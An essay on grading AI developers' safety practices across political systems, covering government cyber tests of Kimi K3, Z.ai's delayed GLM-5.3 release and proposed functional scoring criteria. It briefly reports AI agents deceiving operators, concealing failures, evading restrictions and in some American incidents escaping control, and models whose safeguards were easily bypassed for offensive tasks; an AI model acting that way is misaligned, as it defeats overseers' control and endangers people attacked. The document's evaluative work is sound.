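In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations.

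A less capable model is in one sense less dangerous, but its lower capability doesn't count as safety work by Moonshot. Kimi K3's safeguards are more relevant, and they didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The American models had their extra filters off for these capability tests, so the step counts can't show which company's safeguards are better.

### A tester with a national interest

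The strongest reason to distrust these results is that CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. In an action plan, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and compare American AI with that of adversaries. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has since compared the spread of Chinese open-weight models with that of Huawei's network equipment, and its recommendations begin with building an American alternative.

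This interest can affect what CAISI chooses to measure. Its DeepSeek evaluation covered cost and adoption as well as safety, and counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI later found that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of such narratives in Chinese and 7% in English. Some users will reasonably care about these results, but they aren't evidence about severe risks, and neither are results from Chinese tests for compliance with official values.

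National interest is a weaker explanation for the results on safeguards. CAISI also published favourable findings about GLM-5.2, including that it resisted public hijacking attacks and was probably the most capable open-weight model. UK AISI's own tests of hacking ability produced a similar estimate to CAISI's, putting GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leading closed models. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Britain is an American ally, and it concerns what the model can do rather than what it refuses to do. But CAICT's tests also found weak safeguards in Chinese coding models, and CAICT had no reason to favour American interests.

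Some of CAISI's tests are private, which stops companies from training on the questions but means outsiders can't check them. A Chinese and an American institute could each run the other's tests on the same models. The objection would be much weaker if their results agreed, and any disagreements would at least show outsiders which tests to examine.

Good scores on safeguards don't guarantee good conduct either. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control, whereas agents in some incidents at American companies had. The American incidents are partly due to more capable agents and greater disclosure.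 Still, companies near the top of the AI Safety Index have had some of the most serious known failures, so their grades don't show that they have avoided harm.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the best recent example of safety work by a Chinese company without a framework. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners.

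Z.ai had a clear reason for caution. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build exploits, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It says this ability "developed faster than we expected". But Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so the improvement can't have been a complete surprise.

However, Z.ai announced the length of the delay at the start, and its model card gives no threshold, safety results or conditions for release. It's therefore unclear what finding would have made Z.ai wait a third week or keep the weights private permanently. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

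In later tests, the AI security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks and completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to the Straits Times. Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to bypass and measured working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own restricted Mythos model. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous, but Irregular's results also suggest that the safeguards are weak. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people use or modify the model once the weights are public.

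The delay may have helped defenders more than it improved the model. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software, and it offered free scans to the maintainers of open-source projects. If maintainers fix those flaws before attackers get a capable model, even a short delay could prevent real harm. None of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators directly covers whether a developer helps defenders in this way. That's a poor fit, but it isn't specific to China, since the same gap applies when Anthropic's models find flaws.

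The licence is another unusual safeguard. According to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), some companies that sell access to the model must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a certain level. This requirement could constrain large hosting companies even after Z.ai has given up technical control of the weights. It won't stop a criminal who runs a private copy, and Z.ai would have to enforce it against companies in other countries.

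The AI Safety Index could still give Z.ai credit for most of this. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than two months before the announcement, so the current grades could not have taken the delay into account. The next edition could count the partners' work as external testing before release, provided they were independent and had meaningful access. To get credit from SaferAI too, Z.ai would need a framework. It could start one by publishing which test result made it hold back GLM-5.3 and promising to hold back the next model that reaches the same level.

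## How could criteria be built that work across political systems?

An assessor could build fairer criteria by describing the job to be done, accepting any arrangement that does it, recording the strength of the evidence separately from the score, and checking that all graders use the scale in the same way. Organisations that grade governments have tried versions of these steps, with mixed results. Such criteria would probably help G42 a little. They would help Chinese developers mainly by changing some zeros to "unknown", because nobody has yet shown that the companies or their regulators do the missing work on severe risks.

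### Describe the job

Many current criteria describe a document or an organisation chart. METR defines one of its elements as "commitments to halt model development" and another as "intentions to implement both internal and external oversight mechanisms". A ministry could stop every dangerous model in its country, and the developers there would still lack both elements if they hadn't put these commitments and intentions in writing.

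The table applies the idea of functional equivalence by restating some METR and SaferAI criteria as functions, so that different institutions can get credit for performing them.

| Present criterion | The job | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee oversees risk decisions | Someone who doesn't profit from a release can stop it | Board committee, regulator, outside trust |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A dangerous model doesn't reach users before its safeguards are ready | Company rule, state approval, licence condition |
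| Strong speak-up culture | A worker who sees a danger can tell someone able to act, without losing their job | Anonymous channel, union, state inspectorate |
| Outsiders replicate capability tests | Someone other than the developer gets the same results | Private laboratory, university, government institute |

It's easy to describe what a safeguard must do in terms that are neutral but useless. Every developer could claim to "manage risk responsibly", for example. A good way to test a criterion's wording is to look for an arrangement that meets it but would allow a dangerous model to be released, and for one that would prevent the release but doesn't meet it. The testers should include people who know Chinese and Gulf institutions well, since they will think of arrangements that a team in Paris or California would miss.

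One possible criterion is that someone independent of commercial pressure can stop a release. China's internet regulator seems to meet it because it can suspend a chatbot, but it mostly checks for harmful or banned content and might approve a model that helps people make pathogens. A board of directors could have the power to stop a release but never see the test results. A better criterion would therefore require that someone who doesn't profit from a release can stop it because of a severe risk, and sees the test results in time to do so.

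Some criteria don't need this treatment because there are few ways to do the job they assess, such as testing whether a model can help with a biological attack. Arrangements vary most in governance, which accounts for 20 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. Considering four possible arrangements for every criterion would increase SaferAI's judgements from 780 to 3,120. Doing so only for governance would bring the total to 1,500, which is still a lot of extra work for a small non-profit.

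### Accept the best route

SaferAI already accepts alternative kinds of evidence for some criteria. For safeguards on deployed models, Stelling and colleagues score how precisely a company defines its measures (d), its proof that they are sufficient (p), and outside verification (v). The section score is the larger of 0.6d + 0.4p and v, so a company with strong outside verification can get full marks even if it scores poorly on the other two. SaferAI scores protection of model weights similarly.

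None of the twelve companies gained from this rule in either section, because none scored above 25% for outside verification. G42 came within five points on deployment safeguards, with 30% for its own measures and 25% for verification. The rule is good, but there is no evidence yet that it can help a company with an unusual approach.

For oversight, SaferAI instead averages the scores for two routes, a board committee and a body outside the board. OpenAI got 90% for its board committee and 0% for an outside body, so it scored 45%. That score is too low if one overseer is enough.

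A second overseer may still deserve some credit. Suppose one overseer would catch a dangerous release 90% of the time and another 75% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them catches it 97.5% of the time (1 − 0.1 × 0.25). If both rely on the same misleading report, the second may add nothing, and the figure stays at 90%. Averaging the two gives 82.5%, which is too low in both cases. A rubric would do better to score the best overseer and add a small bonus for a second one that gets its information independently.

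Scoring a company on its best route also risks giving credit for something that only half works. If the auditor is independent but has no power, and the chief executive has power but isn't independent, adding up their strengths would give the company a good score even though nobody there can do the job. Each route should therefore score no higher than its weakest essential part.

### Separate "unknown" from "absent"

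SaferAI's 0% for a subject that a framework doesn't mention is a reasonable mark for the document, but it is weak evidence about the company. G42, for example, has a board of directors, but its framework doesn't specify whether the board could stop a model.

An assessor could instead give each arrangement one of five labels:

- **Shown:** outsiders have seen it work.
- **Binding:** a published law, licence or contract requires it.
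- **Promised:** the company says it exists.
- **Unknown:** there is no good evidence either way.
- **Absent:** there is good evidence that it doesn't exist, such as the company's own answer to a survey.

The total score then becomes a range. Suppose a company earns 15 points out of 100 on the criteria that outsiders can assess, and the remaining criteria, worth 40 points, are unknown. Its total lies between 15, which is what it has demonstrated, and 55, which it would get with full marks on everything it hasn't shown. A range this wide accurately describes the evidence but often won't support a ranking, which can make it harder for an index to get press coverage.

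The best precedent for rating rules separately from results is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF (2013) set out a method in which countries assess one another and give two kinds of rating. Technical compliance ratings cover whether a country has the laws and institutions that FATF recommends, and effectiveness ratings cover whether its system achieves 11 outcomes. FATF's *5th Round Revised Methodology* keeps both kinds.

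Pakistan shows how far technical compliance and effectiveness can diverge. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the country complied with 38 of the 40 technical recommendations but had reached at least moderate effectiveness on only one of the 11 outcomes. Timing may explain some of this gap, because a government can pass a law much faster than it can win convictions under it. But a single combined score would have hidden the problem. Assessments of G42's promise of outside audits and China's rules for chatbots likewise need to examine results separately.

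FATF's method is better at finding this problem than at fixing it. The law firm summary *Financial Action Task Force Publishes Report on Effectiveness*, from A&O Shearman, lists continuing weaknesses in identifying companies' real owners and prosecuting offenders. FATF responded by evaluating more often and focusing more on the biggest risks. Assessors of AI frameworks should also expect some developers to improve their documents before their practices.

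FATF is also stricter about missing evidence than the five labels are. FATF's *Handout 5th Round Methodology* makes the country responsible for demonstrating that its action is effective. That's fair when assessors have visited and asked for proof. Dawn reports, for example, that a 15-member delegation went to Pakistan to check one action plan. A company that ignores the Future of Life Institute's survey has revealed much less than a government that can't answer visiting inspectors.

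China and Saudi Arabia are both members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), so both governments have already agreed to let foreign assessors judge results. But that agreement covers financial crime, where a bad rating can affect a country's access to foreign banks, and no AI assessor has comparable influence.

### Check the graders

Clearer criteria still depend on the people applying them. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has a lot of experience with this problem because it asks more than 4,200 experts to rate their countries on matters such as political killings. *The V-Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt et al., 2026) explains how the project corrects for experts who use the same scale differently.

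V-Dem has about five experts rate each case independently. In its model, each expert perceives the case's true quality with some error, then chooses a grade using personal cut-offs. Suppose a company's oversight has a true quality of 1.0 and two experts both perceive it without error. If one calls anything above 0.8 "good" and the other requires 1.2, they will give different grades even though they perceive the same quality.

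V-Dem estimates these cut-offs partly with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. They name no country or year, so every expert can rate them. If an expert in Beijing consistently grades the same vignettes one letter higher than an expert in Berkeley, a B from Beijing is roughly equivalent to a C from Berkeley. V-Dem also has some experts rate a second country, gives less weight to erratic ratings, and publishes an uncertainty range with each estimate.

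An AI index could do a simple version of this before its next edition. One vignette might describe a regulator that can block any model, has twice demanded changes, and publishes none of its test results. Another might describe a company with an impressive framework and a board that has never questioned a launch. Panellists would grade these before seeing the real companies.

Pemstein and colleagues admit that the correction can't find differences between experts when too few of them have rated the same cases. An AI index would have this problem if it used Chinese experts only for Chinese companies. The index would gain less from the correction if every panellist graded every company, because a strict panellist would lower all the grades by a similar amount.

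A bigger limitation is that unlabelled vignettes measure how strict a grader is in general, not whether they are stricter with Chinese companies. To test for that, an assessor could give many graders the same description, but tell a random half that the company is in Hangzhou and the rest that it is in San Francisco. Seven panellists would be too few for a reliable result, but the institute could recruit other experts.

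Differences in how experts from different countries apply the same criteria may turn out to be small. De la Cerda, Leslie and colleagues used vignettes to compare how experts placed political parties on an economic left-right scale, and found statistically significant but small variations across Europe, the Americas, Australia and Israel. That's encouraging, but their sample doesn't cover China or the Gulf, and "left" and "right" are much more familiar than "adequate safeguards against loss of control".

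SaferAI could also learn from how V-Dem handles disagreement. Stelling and colleagues had reviewers discuss the scores until few disagreements remained, which can correct mistakes but also hides how uncertain the scores were. If SaferAI published two graders' independent first scores alongside the agreed ones, readers could see which criteria people interpret differently.

### One criterion from start to finish

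SaferAI's oversight section is a good test because its wording is tied to company law. Half of its score depends on whether the board "has a committee that provides oversight over all decisions involving risk", and the other half on a body outside the board. The section makes up 5% of a company's total.

The new wording is the one above: someone who doesn't profit from a release can stop it because of a severe risk, and sees the test results in time. This has four essential parts, namely power, independence, information and coverage of severe risks. The score for a route is its lowest score on these parts, and the company gets the score of its best route:

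score = max over routes of min(power, independence, information, coverage)

The new scores below are illustrative and use SaferAI's scale. Another grader might choose different scores but would have to explain which part was stronger or weaker.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This justifies scores of about 90% for power and coverage, and 75% for information. Directors are separate from management but still have a duty towards the company, so 50% for independence seems fair. The route therefore scores 50%. The US government has also restricted models, but it has no regular procedure for checking every release, so that route would score lower. The evidence for the board's power is a company promise. A complete rescoring would also need to include the section on responsibility for managing risk in OpenAI's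 separate *Frontier Governance Framework*.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board sees test results and reviews decisions on severe risks. Its members are all G42 executives, though none works in sales, so a grader could give it about 25% at most for independence. The outside auditors are more independent but have no stated power to stop a release. American chip licences can limit what G42 buys, but they don't let the US government decide on each model. Of the known checks on G42, the board therefore scores highest, at 25%.

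It is unclear whether G42's board has real power. If it does, it would score at most 50% by the standard applied to OpenAI, so G42's result is a range of 25–50%.

Z.ai has no framework, so it would get 0% under the old wording if SaferAI scored it. China's internet regulator has power over public services and doesn't share Z.ai's profits, but it gets 0% for coverage because content rules don't count as covering severe risks. The whole regulatory route therefore gets 0%.

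Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons, which is evidence that someone there can hold back a model. The public doesn't know who made the decision or whether that person could have resisted pressure to release the weights. A decision-maker inside the company would score at most 50% for independence, as at OpenAI, so Z.ai's score is 0–50%.

| Developer | Old score | New score | Best route with evidence | Label |
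|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 45% | 50% | Board committee | Promised |
| G42 | 0% | 25–50% | Committee of executives | Promised; directors' role unknown |
| Z.ai | 0% if scored | 0–50% | None for severe risks | Unknown |

The change adds at least 1.25 points to G42's overall score and only 0.25 to OpenAI's. Z.ai is not guaranteed any gain, but it now has a clear way to improve its score, by saying who can stop a release and giving an outsider some evidence.

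The new wording would make the largest difference if China changed its rules. Suppose the regulator tested every powerful model, including open-weight models, for severe risks before release and could refuse permission. If Z.ai then scored at least 50% on all four parts, it would match or beat OpenAI without publishing a framework. Under the old wording it would still score 0%, which would be clearly unfair.

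The change can also lower American companies' scores. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that receives risk reports and comments on policy changes. These roles keep the trust informed but don't show that it can stop a release. The trust would score much lower unless Anthropic provided evidence of that power.

### Protect the scores from pressure

The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business, shows that a ranking can go wrong even when its method is published. The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) said that the Bank had designed the method "with no single country in mind", but the Bank found irregularities in two editions. Khusoko's *World Bank Discontinues Ease of Doing Business Report* (2021) lists the affected countries as China, Saudi Arabia,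 the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan.

China originally ranked 78th in the 2018 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale attributed the changes to China's data to two kinds of pressure inside the Bank, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) reports that insiders responding to government pressure pressed the researchers, who changed their findings. The 2018 edition came out in October 2017, but staff didn't report the problems internally until June 2020, according to the World Bank (2021). The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

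The four steps would not have prevented this. An assessor also needs to bar anyone who raises money or negotiates with companies from editing scores, and to record every change made after the first grading and the reason for it. People who helped write a framework shouldn't score it, which would exclude SaferAI's staff from grading G42 on their own. These precautions matter more as governments and customers start to use the ratings, because companies then have more to gain from getting a rating changed.

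The Future of Life Institute's confidential grading may protect a panellist in Beijing from pressure, but it would also make an altered grade harder to notice. Publishing individual grades under anonymous labels wouldn't help much when only one panellist works in China, because readers might still identify that person. The institute could instead have an outside auditor check the original grades against the published averages.

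Critics also objected to what Doing Business measured. Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) accused the index of pushing governments to remove protections for workers and the environment. The institute had campaigned for years to end the index, so it isn't a neutral source, but governments have a reason to change whatever raises their rank. Similarly, if a rubric rewards board committees, companies will create more of them. Adding a name to an organisation chart is less likely to satisfy a rubric that rewards the ability to stop a release.

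### Common anchors

Assessors can draw some of their criteria from three existing sources that have some support both in the West and in China or the Gulf. Each source is useful for a different part of a rubric.

The Seoul Commitments are the best basis for deciding what companies must publish, because an assessor who marks down a signatory such as Z.ai for having no thresholds is holding it to its own promise. That argument doesn't work for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which never signed. Samadi's personal essay *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* points out that the commitments left open what each threshold would mean in practice. Two signatories could set very different limits and both claim to have complied.

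ISO standards, which have Chinese as well as Western backing, can supply the vocabulary and the questions about process, but not a threshold for biological risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that these standards are often abstract, predate the most advanced AI and change too slowly to keep up with it.

The International AI Safety Report is most useful for the list of risks, since it describes what experts agree on. However, it isn't a standard, and it can't supply a consensus where scientists disagree. Evidence that a risk exists also doesn't determine how much of it is acceptable.

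*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* offers a useful way to handle that disagreement by separating problems that lack a scientific consensus, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where people know what to do but haven't done it. An assessor can fairly mark down any company for leaving out a step that everyone accepts. It makes less sense to give a Chinese developer a very low mark for failing to solve a problem that Western developers haven't solved either.

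From SaferAI's results, Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion. It would get 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. They suggest that companies could adopt existing good governance practices, whereas good methods for estimating AI risk may still need to be invented. Governance is therefore the area where it is fairest to demand more now, and where criteria most need flexible wording.

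### Objections to flexible criteria

Scoring a missing document as "unknown" instead of zero could encourage secrecy, since a company might publish nothing and claim that its regulator knows everything. The lower end of the score range removes most of this advantage, because unknown arrangements add nothing to it. An index of public accountability should rank companies by the lower end alone.

Some information is too sensitive to publish, including details of dangerous tests. An outside inspector could examine it and publish answers to a few fixed questions: did the company test whether this model could help with biological weapons, who saw the result, and could that person have stopped the release? Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which will be difficult between the United States and China. A company that refuses every inspector should keep its "unknown" rating, and readers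 can draw their own conclusions if it keeps refusing for several years.

A regulator may also lack independence from a developer that the state owns or wants to succeed. This objection is strong in Abu Dhabi, where G42's chairman is the national security adviser, and it also applies in Beijing. Graders should therefore score independence within each route rather than assume that a public body has it. They could check whether the regulator or its political superiors gain from the release, whether they can remove an official who blocks it, and whether the regulator has ever refused a company it favours. The same questions apply to an American board whose directors own shares, or to a government that sees its AI companies as an advantage over China.

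Criteria that measure whether anyone could stop a dangerous release will sometimes produce low scores for whole countries, however careful an individual developer is. A careful company with nobody to check it is still a larger risk than one with a good check, so the low score is warranted even though it can seem unfair in a place without independent courts or regulators. The company can improve its own score by giving the power to stop a release to someone outside the government, such as a foreign auditor or a trust.

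Some information has to be public in every political system, however flexibly the criteria are worded. A criminal could use Z.ai's open weights to attack a hospital in Nairobi, and the hospital cannot check whether a private agreement between Z.ai and Beijing protects it. People outside a developer's country bear part of the risk but have no vote there, so they have a reasonable claim to know at least the developer's thresholds for severe risks, who can stop a release, and how the developer will warn other countries about a serious incident. Developers can disclose this without publishing test questions or attack methods.

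An assessor could report this minimum as a separate pass or fail, so that good marks elsewhere can't hide a failure. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba would currently fail because they have not published thresholds, and so would Mistral, Nvidia, Cohere and Naver. G42 would pass the threshold requirement.
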